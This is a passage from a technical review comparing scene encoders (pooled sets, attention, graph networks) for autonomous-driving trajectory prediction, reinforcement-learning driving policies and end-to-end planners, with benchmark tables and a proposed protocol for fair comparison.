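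The loss fell steadily as computation increased, and the usual distance errors fell too, although the loss curve began to flatten. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that the models may have been approaching the limit of what can be predicted, or may have been held back by repeated data or limited input from perception.

They then adapted the models to drive the ego vehicle along a given route and ran them in 30-second simulations, in which some of the other road users followed recordings and others reacted. At each step, the software generated 128 possible continuations and chose one that was typical of the set, with an adjustment for progress. A run failed if the vehicle collided or if it covered a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. Failures fell as training computation rose, but the count doesn't show how much collisions fell, because it also includes runs that were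 only too slow or too fast.

Earlier studies often found that better open-loop scores didn't lead to better closed-loop driving. Baniodeh and colleagues point out that those studies compared models with different architectures and training objectives, whereas theirs changed only the scale. They suggest that a simple architecture with minimal inductive bias is an important part of the result, but this is a hypothesis because they trained no graph model for comparison. A graph network trained on the same data might have improved at the same rate, or it might have performed better at small compute budgets and worse at large ones.

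Unlike Wayformer, the models in the scaling study use a single coordinate frame centred on the ego vehicle, so they have to learn from data that a rotated scene is the same scene. Large amounts of data can make this workable. This is compatible with the view of Xu and colleagues that building in that symmetry matters less at larger scale, although the scaling study didn't compare coordinate frames either.

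### Measured running times

Operation counts predict delay poorly, so measurements on the same chip are more useful. *Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling* (2026) reports times for four predictors on an NVIDIA V100 graphics processor. The paper's model, SEAM, uses its previous forecasts to identify an agent's likely endpoints and applies extra attention to the lanes and agents there.

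| Predictor | One scene, from the beginning | One scene, reusing earlier results | 32 scenes, reusing earlier results | Brier-minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 118 ms | – | 680 ms (no reuse) | 1.91 |
| DeMo | 139 ms | 39 ms | 83 ms | 1.84 |
| RealMotion | 86 ms | 24 ms | 88 ms | 1.93 |
| SEAM | 91 ms | 28 ms | 50 ms | 1.84 |

Much of the difference in speed comes from reusing earlier results. DeMo is slower than QCNet when it processes the whole history, but three times as fast when it processes only the latest stretch. The comparison ran QCNet without reuse, although relative encoding would let it keep earlier results too.

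The decoder can take longer to run than the encoder. Zhou and colleagues measured 69 milliseconds for QCNet and 143 for their first, step-by-step version of ModeSeq. Both models use the same encoder, so the extra 74 milliseconds come after it. When both produced three futures instead of six, the times fell to 63 and 86 milliseconds. The SEAM paper also attributes QCNet's delay to its repeated decoding steps and its prediction of the trajectory in segments.

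Absolute running times from different papers are hard to compare. QCNet takes 118 milliseconds in one paper, 69 in another and 38 in *A Unified Framework for Trajectory Prediction with Explicit Planning and Reaction Decomposition*. The reported model sizes are nearly the same, so the threefold difference probably comes from the hardware, the code and the scenes. A team choosing an encoder would have to time the candidates on its own chip.

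At 50 km/h, a car travels about 1.6 metres in 118 milliseconds and 0.4 metres in 28. These distances are much larger than the few centimetres that separate the best predictors. The software can use the age of its input to move every agent forward, so the delay doesn't add an error of that size to the forecast. The delay reduces accuracy most when something changes during it, for example when C starts to brake just after the predictor has read the scene.

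### Which conditions favour which encoder

The choice of encoder probably depends most on the amount of training data. Doubling the width of VectorNet's first stage left the error unchanged on its private dataset, which has 2.2 million training tracks, but raised it from 3.67 to 3.93 metres on Argoverse, which has 211,000 training sequences. With a few thousand examples or fewer, a sparse graph with a sensible edge rule and relative encoding leaves the network less to learn. At the size of the public datasets, attention between neighbours with relative encoding has performed best. With hundreds of thousands of hours of driving, a plain transformer over the whole scene becomes a reasonable choice, and its simplicity makes it easier to enlarge.

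The number of agents matters mainly if the software needs forecasts for many of them. VectorNet and Wayformer encode the scene again for each target, which then takes a lot of computation. But a small model that does this can still be fast for moderate numbers of targets, because a graphics processor handles many in parallel. SEAM treats each agent as a target, processes them all in one batch and takes 38 milliseconds on average to produce joint forecasts for an Argoverse 2 scene.

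In very crowded scenes, attention is better limited to neighbours, which spreads the weights over fewer agents and reduces computation. If agents rarely affect one another, as on the German motorways in highD, a predictor without an interaction encoder may do just as well, and training one is the easiest way to find out.

When computing time is limited, reusing earlier results and simplifying the decoder may save more time than replacing attention with a sparse graph, except in scenes with thousands of tokens, where processing token pairs takes most of the time. An ensemble of ten models takes ten times as long as a single model unless the models run in parallel, so the top Argoverse 2 scores are a poor guide to what a car could run. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that even IMR's decoder is too demanding for many real-time uses.

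How much map structure the encoder can rely on depends on the map's quality. LaneGCN's edges are useful if the map correctly records which lanes connect, but misleading if, for example, it still shows a ramp as open after construction has closed it. VectorNet needs only the shapes and attributes of map elements, so it can use a map without lane connections. Its attention can also learn to give more weight to how other cars are moving, but only if the training data include incorrect maps. Where the map exists only as an image, the encoder can combine a convolutional network for the image with graph layers for the vehicles, as Daoud and El-Darieby do for roundabouts.

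## Choosing an encoder for a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning

The best encoder for prediction may not be the best one for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. A predictor learns from recordings, which contain the true future of every agent. A policy gets only a reward for its own actions, so its encoder has to learn which vehicles matter from a much weaker signal. The policy's task is also narrower, because it outputs a decision for the ego vehicle and doesn't forecast what other road users will do.

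### Where the encoder fits in

At each step, the software observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$, and receives a reward $r$ and a new state $s'$. In the merge, the state could be the positions and speeds of the four vehicles, and the actions could be to slow down, hold speed or speed up. The encoder turns the state into a vector, and a small network called the head turns that vector into a decision.

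In Q-learning, the head outputs a number $Q(s,a)$ for each action. This number estimates the total reward that the software will collect if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards. Training moves the estimate towards a target:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.95, speeding up earns a reward of 1, and the best action in the next state has a value of 8. The target is then 1 + 0.95 × 8 = 8.6. If speeding up causes a crash with a penalty of 5, the episode ends and the target is −5. The encoder learns about truck C only from such differences between targets, and the crash may happen several seconds after C begins to brake.

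In policy gradient methods, the head outputs a probability for each action, and training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than a second head estimated. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a widely used version that limits how far one update can change the probabilities. Q-learning can reuse recorded steps from another driver, but PPO needs fresh experience from the current policy. A slow encoder therefore also reduces the amount of experience PPO can learn from in a given training time.

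### Pooled sets and graphs for lane changes

Huegle and colleagues compared pooled sets with a graph on a 1,000-metre, three-lane circular motorway simulated in SUMO. The graph policy adds one graph convolution before the pooled-set sum. In the merge, this would let A's vector incorporate C's speed before the encoder sums the vectors.

In the comparison, each type of network had 20 training runs for finding good settings, and the results average ten further runs. All the policies were trained with Q-learning on datasets of 500,000 recorded steps, in which a rule-based driver changed lanes at random whenever it could. Because the data was recorded in advance, no encoder could benefit from collecting better experience.

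The graph policy did better than pooled sets except in very light traffic, where vehicles rarely interact. With 90 cars on the road, the difference had a p-value of 0.0011. A network that concatenated the vectors of six neighbours, the vehicles ahead and behind in each of three lanes, also beat pooled sets in heavy traffic. The graph's lead over this network had a p-value of 0.0848, which the paper calls significant but which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Much of the benefit may therefore come from encoding which vehicle is in which position, which doesn't require a graph. The training scenes had no more than 60 cars, so the 90-car test also partly measures how well each encoder generalises to denser traffic.

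Huegle and colleagues tried two sets of edges. One connected the ego vehicle to its neighbours, and the other also connected each nearby vehicle to its own neighbours. The second performed only slightly better, which suggests that the ego vehicle's direct neighbours matter most for lane changes. Indirect interactions, in which one vehicle affects the ego vehicle through another, may matter more in a merge.

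In a harder scenario, the road had extra fast lanes along two 250-metre sections, and the traffic included trucks and motorcycles. Pooled sets slightly outperformed the graph, which Huegle and colleagues suppose was because the vehicles had less need to interact. The learned policy spent 39.0% of its driving time in the fast lanes, which the simulator's rule-based driver rarely used. In this scenario, the information given to the encoder mattered far more than the choice between a set and a graph. A version that received information about only its own lane and the two beside it was much slower, because it couldn't detect the fast lane.

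None of these results shows which encoder avoids more crashes, because a safety module blocked every unsafe lane change and fixed controllers handled acceleration and following distance. The scores measure how fast the ego vehicle travelled, so a policy that often proposed dangerous lane changes would lose only some speed.

### Ego-attention at an intersection

Leurent and Mercat simulated an intersection where the policy itself has to avoid collisions. The ego vehicle turns left across traffic, and the policy can make it slow down, hold its speed or speed up. The reward is 1 for driving at full speed and −5 for a collision. Leurent and Mercat compared ego-attention with an ordinary network that reads a list of vehicles and a convolutional network that reads a grid. The networks had 34,000, 30,000 and 32,000 parameters respectively and used the same training settings. They trained each network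 for 4,000 episodes per random seed, using 120 seeds, far more than is usual in this research.

The list policy learned to accelerate for the early rewards and often crashed. The grid policy learned to brake but then waited until the intersection was completely clear, another case of the frozen robot problem. The ego-attention policy also slowed down, but it went ahead when the gap was large enough and collected clearly more reward than the others.

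The experiment doesn't show that attention caused the improvement, because ego-attention was the only one of the three encoders that used exact positions and didn't depend on the order of the vehicles. A pooled-set encoder also has both properties, but Leurent and Mercat didn't test one.

The two encoders are also more alike than their names suggest. One head of ego-attention computes

$$z = \frac{\sum_j \exp(q_0 \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})\, v_j}{\sum_j \exp(q_0 \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}$$

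where the query $q_0$ comes from the ego vehicle, and the key $k_j$ and value $v_j$ come from vehicle $j$ alone. Both sums add one term per vehicle, and each term depends only on that vehicle and the ego vehicle. A single layer of ego-attention is therefore a pooled-set encoder in which $\phi$ also receives the ego vehicle's state and $\rho$ begins with a division. In the merge, A's term contains nothing about C. The layers after the sum have to work out that A will soon brake, just as they would with ordinary pooling.

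Even so, the policy learned rules of the road from rewards alone. Leurent and Mercat trained one version on a minor road and another on a priority road, then started both from the same traffic situation. The first yielded to oncoming vehicles, and the second drove more aggressively because it had learned that others would give way.

### DecisionPerceiver

Contreras, Poh and colleagues (2026) tested ego-attention directly against pooled sets in *Learning High-Level Decision Making with an Interaction-Aware Attention-Based Network*. Their policy, DecisionPerceiver, uses four latent tokens to collect information from the surrounding vehicles by attention, then joins the result to the ego vehicle's state and passes both to the heads. The latent tokens' queries don't depend on the scene, so each vehicle again contributes a separate term to a sum. The encoder is therefore mathematically another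 pooled-set encoder, with learned weights, although they argue that pooling makes interactions harder to learn and that their network avoids it.

Each policy was trained with PPO in highway-env and tested in 500 runs per scenario. LFFDS is a pooled-set encoder that first converts its inputs into waves with learned frequencies. The last column gives the share of runs that ended early, which the paper uses as its measure of safety.

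| Scenario | Encoder | Speed (m/s) | Reward | Ended early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Pooled sets | 27.53 | 32.69 | 8.8% |
| | LFFDS | 28.07 | 32.70 | 18.0% |
| | Ego-attention | 29.08 | 36.31 | 0% |
| | DecisionPerceiver | 29.25 | 34.66 | 0% |
| Intersection | Pooled sets | 7.01 | 4.20 | 32.6% |
| | LFFDS | 7.14 | 4.33 | 33.2% |
| | Ego-attention | 6.88 | 4.55 | 27.4% |
| | DecisionPerceiver | 8.24 | 4.24 | 43.2% |
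| Roundabout | Pooled sets | 9.77 | 17.90 | 5.4% |
| | LFFDS | 10.07 | 17.93 | 5.2% |
| | Ego-attention | 9.33 | 18.28 | 0% |
| | DecisionPerceiver | 9.95 | 18.05 | 0% |

The paper's summary is more favourable to DecisionPerceiver than this table. It concludes that DecisionPerceiver consistently achieved a higher average speed than the other policies, but LFFDS was faster in the roundabout. It also reports a collision rate 5 to 8 times lower than the strongest baseline's in two of the three scenarios. Ego-attention had no early endings in those two scenarios either, so the ratio holds only against the pooled-set policies. The largest gain in speed, about 15%, came at the intersection, where DecisionPerceiver had the most early endings of the four policies.

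Ego-attention had the highest reward, the quantity that training is meant to maximize, in all three scenarios. DecisionPerceiver came third at the intersection. Its high speed there may reflect riskier driving more than a better representation of traffic, since the penalty for a collision is only 1, no more than the bonus for reaching the goal.

Contreras and colleagues criticize graph networks for being hard to train with many agents, but didn't include one in their comparison. They also don't report how many parameters each policy has or how many times they trained it. The 500 test runs measure how well one trained network drives, but another training run with the same encoder might produce a policy that drives very differently. DecisionPerceiver also chose from nine actions that allow half lane changes and smaller changes of speed, and this finer set raised its reward on the motorway.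 It is unclear whether the other policies could use the same actions.

### Graph attention policies

Graph attention was first used in this line of work for imitation learning. *DiGNet* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2020) trained networks to copy 7.6 hours of expert driving in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The networks received the same inputs but differed in how they processed the surrounding vehicles. Each network then drove 400 episodes on each of six maps, two of them new to the networks. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each network reached its goal without a collision.

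| Network | Four training maps, average | New map, Town04 | New map, Town10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no graph | 67.4 | 60.5 | 38.2 |
| Graph convolution, equal weights | 71.5 | 68.5 | 55.2 |
| Graph convolution, weights by distance | 73.9 | 64.0 | 62.5 |
| Graph attention | 78.1 | 71.0 | 68.0 |
| Graph attention and map image (DiGNet) | 78.4 | 72.8 | 67.2 |
| DiGNet with direct steering and pedal commands | 72.3 | 67.5 | 49.0 |

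This is one of the clearer results in favour of graph attention, because the first four rows differ only in how they process the vehicles. The network without a graph scored lowest, but that result is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't explain how the network combines the vehicles. If it reads them as an ordered list, its low score may come from sensitivity to order. The last row changes a choice outside the encoder. DiGNet outputs a target speed and direction, which a separate controller turns into steering and pedal commands. When the network output those commands itself, its success rate in Town10 fell by 18 points, which is more than the gap between graph attention and either kind of graph convolution.

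A year later, *DQ-GAT* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2021) trained a similar network by Q-learning. The network has two graph attention layers, and each vehicle's vector also includes a summary of a top-down image of the road. The policy chooses a target speed of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 km/h. A collision subtracts 50 from the reward, and driving at full speed adds 1 per step.

Cai and colleagues compared DQ-GAT with two imitation policies, a learned switch between them and a rule-based driver. In the four training scenarios, DQ-GAT succeeded in 98.9% of episodes and took 6.0 seconds on average, compared with 94.5% and 8.2 seconds for the rule-based driver. The researchers attribute the improvement to reinforcement learning, and their results can't show how much graph attention contributed.

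A separate set of training curves does compare encoders trained by reinforcement learning. Graph attention reached a higher reward than graph convolutions with equal weights, graph convolutions with weights based on distance, and a convolutional network that received only images. The comparison did not include a pooled-set policy. The graph convolution with equal weights may be a rough substitute, because on a complete graph it averages all the vehicles. But that average would include the ego vehicle's own features, which a well-designed pooled-set encoder handles separately.

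### Several connected vehicles, and a causal filter

In cooperative control, one system chooses actions for several connected vehicles that share what they observe. Graph networks suit this task because they output one vector per node, which the head can turn into an action for that vehicle. A pooled-set encoder outputs a single vector for the whole scene, so it needs a separate ego-centred input for each vehicle. Graph networks are therefore more convenient here, but this isn't evidence that they lead to safer decisions.

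*Causal-Inspired Multi-Agent Decision-Making via Graph Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses several baselines from work on mixed and connected traffic. Despite the title, its experiment has only one automated vehicle, among 15 simulated human drivers at a highway-env intersection, so it tests the encoders but not cooperation between automated vehicles.

Wang and colleagues add a filter before the policy network. A graph convolution first compresses the scene into a short vector for each vehicle. Training then splits this information into two parts that should be statistically independent. It rewards the first part for adding information about the right action beyond what the second part provides. The method uses the first part to rebuild the graph, with a penalty for keeping many edges, and passes the new graph to the policy. Wang and colleagues call the remaining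 features causal, but the driving results test only whether those features are useful.

The table shows the percentage of 2,000 test episodes that ended in a collision. D3QN is a form of Q-learning that reduces overestimation of action values and estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action.

| Policy | Left turn | Straight on | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph convolution, basic Q-learning | 27.40 | 15.45 | 12.40 |
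| Graph convolution, D3QN | 22.35 | 14.20 | 9.20 |
| Graph attention, D3QN | 19.40 | 17.00 | 11.35 |
| Convolution and attention, D3QN | 20.15 | 14.45 | 10.25 |
| Convolution and attention, D3QN, causal filter | 13.50 | 11.35 | 7.00 |

The fourth row is a comparable baseline for the filter because it also combines graph convolution, graph attention and D3QN. The average speeds are nearly equal (on left turns, 7.87 m/s without the filter and 7.81 m/s with it), so the filter didn't reduce collisions simply by slowing the car. However, the filter adds a network and training objectives, and Wang and colleagues don't report a version with the same extra capacity but no filter.

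The second and third rows differ only in the type of graph layer. Switching from graph convolution to attention cut left-turn collisions by three percentage points but increased collisions in the other two tasks. Keeping graph convolution and changing the learning algorithm cut left-turn collisions by five points. Every policy in the table uses a graph, so the experiment can't show whether a graph is needed.

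### What large-scale self-play suggests

In self-play, copies of one policy drive the agents in the simulation, so the traffic becomes more skilled as the policy improves. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a policy this way for 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in a simulator called Gigaflow. Training took under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. The policy has six million parameters. Its encoder pools each kind of object, such as lanes, road edges and vehicles, as a separate set, and has no layer that passes information between the representations of other vehicles.

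The policy nevertheless set records on the closed-loop benchmarks CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax (a simulator built on Waymo's recordings) without training on any of them. In Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged five of these to be avoidable and the policy's fault. In Gigaflow itself, with all drivers set to prioritize safety, the policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents.

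The policy also learned to negotiate. In one test, an obstruction forces several motorway lanes to merge into one. After a billion training steps, cars could not yet merge across multiple lanes, but after 100 billion, all of them got through without incident. Removing a relevant vehicle from the input changed the policy's choice of action. The policy could also ignore irrelevant vehicles nearby, such as a car parked a few metres away.

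These results show that a strong policy doesn't need explicit interaction layers if it gets enough experience. One likely reason is that the policy chooses a new action several times a second. It doesn't have to infer from C's braking that A will slow down, because it can respond when A does. A predictor that forecasts eight seconds ahead can't correct itself this way. The policy would also have difficulty detecting C's braking, because it has no memory and its inputs include other vehicles' speeds but not their accelerations.

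The results all come from one type of encoder, so they don't show that pooled sets are the best choice. An encoder with attention might reach the same skill with far less experience, but its slower speed might cancel out that advantage. Later work has mostly changed other parts of the system. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) keeps pooled sets for the road and the other agents, taking the maximum over each set. *Pictura* (2026) replaces the sets with an image encoder so that the policy can learn from camera views.

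*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) compares the two in a smaller experiment, in which a pooled-set policy and a transformer were trained by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The networks had 596,000 and 638,000 parameters. Each trained for 8 to 10 days on one graphics processor. The pooled-set policy gained 630 years of driving experience in that time, and the transformer gained 57.

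The transformer hit other vehicles less often than the pooled-set policy, despite having a tenth of the training experience. Its collision rate in Waymax was 2.20%, against 4.32% for pooled sets, and it had fewer vehicle collisions on all three sets of CARLA routes. It also completed more of each route, for example 84% against 56% on the CARLA Leaderboard routes. The pooled-set policy included a recurrent network that carries information from one step to the next, while the transformer had no memory. The recurrent network should have helped pooled sets, so the result is more favourable to attention than the figures alone suggest.

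The overall driving scores in CARLA are less clear. Pooled sets scored higher on one group of routes (27 against 17), the transformer scored higher on another (23 against 18), and they nearly tied on the third. The transformer lost many points at red lights. In most of the cases that Sisask and colleagues inspected, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed, which CARLA penalizes but the training reward did not. In 16% of the cases, the car had learned to drive around the stop line through the oncoming lane. These faults in the reward have little to do with how the encoder handles other vehicles.

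Gigaflow's policy scored between 92 and 99 on the same routes and had a collision rate of 0.43% in Waymax. Like the weaker of the two Tartu policies, it uses pooled sets, but it is ten times larger, had about 15 times as much experience and trained on variants of CARLA's own maps. Together, the results suggest that attention can help when model size and training time are limited, and that more training can make up for not using it.

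*DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning on recorded traffic, without self-play, and rewards a policy for staying close to the human driver's path and speed in each recording. It compares a pooled-set policy with 2.3 million parameters to transformer encoders from three earlier planners, which have 2.0 to 2.4 million parameters and were trained with the same method. On a standard set of nuPlan scenarios in which other vehicles react, the pooled-set policy scored 86.51 out of 100, and the transformers scored 78.26, 83.41 and 86.05.

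The gap between pooled sets and the best transformer is too small to mean much without repeated training runs. The transformers were also designed for a different task, so Canevaro and colleagues had to change their inputs and outputs. The training method had a far larger effect. The same pooled-set network scored only 32.36 when trained to copy the human driver's actions directly.

Self-play may not be essential for learning to interact either. *DriveZero* (2026) compares self-play with training a single ego vehicle among recorded and rule-based drivers. Four self-play versions trained for twice as many updates but showed no consistent improvement, averaging between 92.2 and 93.1 over six closed-loop tests. Good results among copies of one policy may also not carry over to real traffic. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play policies can drift away from human behaviour and fail to coordinate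 safely with people. *TerraZero* (2026) notes that Gigaflow trained entirely on synthetic maps. These concerns apply whatever encoder the policy uses.

### How to compare encoders fairly

None of these studies compares pooled sets, ego-attention, a sparse graph and full self-attention under the same conditions. A fair test would include all four and follow these rules:

1. Every encoder receives the same inputs, including positions and speeds relative to the ego vehicle, and chooses from the same actions. The reward, learning algorithm and simulated drivers also stay the same.
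2. The networks have about the same number of parameters. Because equal size doesn't mean equal speed, the researchers report results both after the same number of simulated steps and after the same training time. The Tartu experiment shows how far apart these can be.
3. Each encoder gets the same budget for tuning, such as the 20 runs that Huegle and colleagues allowed. Using identical settings for all of them is easier, but it favours whichever encoder those settings happen to suit.
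4. The researchers train every encoder with many random seeds and publish the spread between the resulting policies, as well as the variation between test drives.
5. All policies have the same safety layer or none. If there is one, the researchers count how often it steps in and repeat the test without it, since it can hide a dangerous policy.
6. Speed and collisions appear side by side, along with the share of trips completed. A policy that never enters the intersection has no collisions.

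The number of seeds depends on how much the results vary. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the collision rate between training runs and $\delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting, a common rule of thumb for the number of runs per encoder is

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

If the collision rate typically varies by five percentage points between runs, detecting a five-point difference between encoders takes 16 runs per encoder, and detecting a two-point difference takes 100. These run counts give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. How precisely the test drives measure each policy's collision rate is a separate safety-testing question.

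Comparing encoders at a single collision penalty can still mislead. At the intersection, DecisionPerceiver drove 1.4 m/s faster than ego-attention, but 16 percentage points more of its episodes ended early. Either policy might have behaved like the other with a different penalty. Training each encoder with several penalties, such as 1, 5 and 25, would produce a curve of collisions against speed for each one. An encoder with fewer collisions at every speed is better for that task. If the curves overlap, the encoders differ only in how cautious their policies became.

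The test should also include scenes in which a vehicle affects the ego vehicle only through another one, as C does in the merge. The researchers could run each scene once with C braking and once with C holding its speed, then measure how soon the policy's actions differ between the two runs. An encoder that relates the other vehicles to each other should let the policy respond earlier. If it doesn't, the extra layers aren't helping in the scenes where they should be most useful.

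For four encoders, each with 20 tuning runs and 16 final runs, the protocol requires 144 training runs for a single collision penalty. This many runs is practical in a light simulator such as highway-env. At 8 to 10 days per run, as in the Tartu experiment, they would occupy one graphics processor for three to four years. A team working at that scale could tune the encoders on shorter runs and train only the two most promising in full.

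## Planners, end-to-end driving and what companies deploy

A planner outputs a path several seconds long, so it depends more than a self-play policy does on assumptions about what other drivers will do. The software can incorporate these assumptions in three ways. It can forecast the traffic and then plan around the forecast, make a separate forecast for each path it is considering, or use one network to produce the forecasts and the path together.

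### One merge, planned three ways

In the four-vehicle merge, cars A and B are 40 metres apart in the lane the ego vehicle needs to join. Suppose the planner requires a 30-metre gap, and truck C's braking will hold A to an average of 16 m/s over the next four seconds.

Software that predicts first and plans afterwards forecasts B's motion before it has a plan for the ego vehicle. If it predicts that B will hold 20 m/s, the predicted gap shrinks by 16 metres to 24, and the ego vehicle stays on the ramp. But B's driver might have eased off to an average of 18 m/s on seeing the ego vehicle edge towards the lane. The gap would then have shrunk by only 8 metres, to 32, and the ego vehicle could have merged. A better encoder could improve the forecast of how A responds to C, but the forecast for B still wouldn't account for the ego vehicle's plan.

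With conditional prediction, the software makes one forecast for staying on the ramp and another for edging over. The planner can then compare a gap of 24 metres with one of 32, start to edge over, and back out if B doesn't slow down. *HYPE* (2025) applies this idea by proposing several paths for the ego vehicle and predicting which parts of the road other vehicles will occupy in each case. Of the three versions it tests on nuPlan, the one whose predictions depend on the proposed path has the best closed-loop scores and a collision rate of 0.005, but it has to make a new prediction for every proposal.

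Conditional forecasts learned from recordings can also be too optimistic. Suppose that in 100 recorded merges, 40 drivers in B's position were going to yield anyway and 60 were not. The merging drivers noticed the difference and entered in front of 36 of the yielding drivers and 4 of the others. B therefore yielded in 36 of the 40 recorded entries, and a simple forecast conditioned on the ego vehicle entering gives a 90% chance of yielding. A planner that relied on that figure and always entered would meet a yielding driver only 40% of the time. This is one way a planner could become too aggressive, as Mustafa and colleagues warned. The forecast improves if the encoder captures the signs that the human drivers noticed, such as B already slowing slightly.

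A joint network predicts the ego vehicle's path and other road users' future trajectories in one computation. Diffusion-Planner, a transformer, does this by diffusion, refining all the trajectories together. In the merge, it could output a consistent future in which the ego vehicle enters and B slows down. But the ego vehicle controls only its own path, which is unsafe if B doesn't slow down, and a single joint output doesn't show what would happen in that case.

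### GraphAD: a few neighbours in place of full attention

In end-to-end driving, one trained network turns sensor data into a planned path. Such networks, including UniAD and VAD, have mostly used attention to model interactions. *GraphAD* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) argues that attention wastes capacity on unimportant road users because it has no built-in knowledge of geometry. The GraphAD network finds road users and map elements in images from six cameras and connects them in a sparse graph.

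GraphAD considers six possible futures for each agent and makes each future a separate node. It connects every such node to the 24 nearest agent nodes and the 8 nearest map elements. The distance between two agent nodes $i$ and $j$ is the closest they will come to each other at any one moment:

$$H(i,j) = \min_t \lVert x_i(t) - x_j(t) \rVert$$

where $x_i(t)$ is the predicted position of node $i$ at time $t$. In the merge, C is 60 metres ahead of the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle averages 20 m/s over the next five seconds and C averages 12 m/s, they end up 20 metres apart. C then ranks above a car that stays 30 metres behind, although that car is closer now. One weakness is that the six futures of just four vehicles could fill all 24 places.

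The edges and the forecasts depend on each other, so GraphAD updates both over three rounds. It starts from typical trajectories, and in each round it chooses neighbours, updates the vectors and predicts new trajectories. To update a node, it combines the node's vector with each neighbour's, passes each pair through a small network and takes the maximum of the outputs. The ego vehicle is one of the agents, and its final vector goes to the planning head with its speed, its acceleration and a route command. A last step can shift the path away from space that the network predicts other road users will occupy.

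The planning test is open-loop and uses nuScenes. Over three seconds, GraphAD's average error was 0.68 metres, and 0.12% of its planned paths hit another road user's recorded position. UniAD's figures were 1.03 metres and 0.31%. In their 2024 preprint, *GraphAD*, Zhang and colleagues show where the improvement comes from by removing parts of a smaller version of the model.

| Parts included | Average error (m) | Collisions (%) |
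|---|---|---|
| No graph, ego motion or final adjustment | 1.39 | 1.13 |
| Graph | 1.35 | 1.07 |
| Ego motion | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Graph and ego motion | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Ego motion and final adjustment | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Graph, ego motion and final adjustment | 0.73 | 0.15 |

Using the ego vehicle's speed and acceleration halves the error, while the graph reduces it by between 1 and 4 centimetres. The graph has a larger relative effect on collisions, but the difference between 0.22% and 0.15% is only about four of the roughly 6,000 validation frames. The table also shows that the final adjustment makes the path safer but moves it further from the one the human driver took, so distance scores penalise the improvement.

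Zhang and colleagues compared the graph directly with attention only for predicting other agents' motion. Replacing all the graph connections with ordinary attention raised minADE from 0.665 to 0.678 metres and left the miss rate at 0.160. They attribute the difference to the graph's knowledge of geometry. However, when they kept the graph's neighbours and used attention only to combine them, minADE was 0.682 metres, slightly worse than with full attention. The graph's small advantage therefore seems to come from combining neighbours by taking the maximum, not from leaving out distant agents. Choosing neighbours by current distance made a similar difference, giving GraphAD a minADE of 0.677 metres. All these gaps are under two centimetres, and Zhang and colleagues report no repeated training runs.

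### GraphWorld: edges only to the ego vehicle

*GraphWorld* (Song, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses an even simpler graph. It selects agents near the ego vehicle and draws one edge from each of them to the ego vehicle. Several candidate plans then collect information from these neighbours by attention. This is ego-attention with a distance limit, so GraphWorld is as much an attention model as a graph model.

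GraphWorld computes interactions and the plan in one network. The network also learns what Song and colleagues call a world state, a set of vectors that summarize the ego vehicle, its neighbours, their recent motion and the map. Another component moves these vectors towards a target based on the predicted traffic and the ego vehicle's plan. The network uses the updated vectors to adjust the ego vehicle's path and the weight given to each possible future of the other agents.

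Song and colleagues added these components to two existing end-to-end networks. They tested SparseDrive on Bench2Drive and nuScenes, and TransFuser on NAVSIM. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator, with 220 short routes covering 44 kinds of interaction. The nuScenes test is open-loop. NAVSIM lies between the two, because the network plans a path once from recorded sensor data and NAVSIM then simulates that path while the other road users follow their recordings. Song and colleagues call NAVSIM closed-loop, but it can't show whether B would have made room.

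| Version | Bench2Drive routes completed successfully | NAVSIM score | nuScenes collisions at 6 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 16.71% | 85.1 | 2.33% |
| With ego-centred graph | 23.89% | 85.5 | 2.19% |
| With ego-centred graph and world state | 25.47% | 90.1 | 1.95% |
| With fully connected graph and world state | – | 85.0 | 2.23% |

On Bench2Drive, the graph accounts for most of the improvement in success rate, equivalent to about 16 more routes. The complete system also raises the driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions, from 44.54 to 51.55. On NAVSIM, the graph adds only 0.4 points, while the world state adds 4.6. The same graph can therefore seem to help a lot or very little, depending on the test and the network it is added to.

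The comparison with a fully connected graph may be weaker evidence for leaving out edges between neighbours than the gap of 5.1 points on NAVSIM suggests. Song and colleagues attribute the gap to noise from those edges, but the fully connected version scores no better than the original network, so it also loses the benefit of the world state. That is a surprisingly large effect for a change of edges. The total score of 90.1 is also hard to reconcile with another of their results. When the component that updates the world state took three steps instead of two, the scores for collisions, staying on the road, progress and time to collision all rose slightly, but the total fell to 89.2.

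Song and colleagues tested distance limits from 5 to 15 metres for neighbours in the interaction graph on nuScenes, and 10 metres gave the lowest error. Increasing the number of neighbours from 8 to 32 raised collisions at six seconds from 1.99% to 2.23%. A limit of 10 metres may suit city streets, but in the motorway merge it would exclude A, B and C. The interaction graph would then be empty, although other parts of the network would still process those vehicles.

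GraphWorld's closed-loop results also depend more on the network it builds on than on the graph. Adding GraphWorld to a version of ThinkTwice that learns from an expert driver's internal features raises the driving score from 63.34 to 76.71, 25 points above the SparseDrive version of GraphWorld. The ThinkTwice version still completes fewer routes successfully than Raw2Drive, another system in the same comparison (44.22% against 50.24%).

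### Why simple rules did so well on nuPlan

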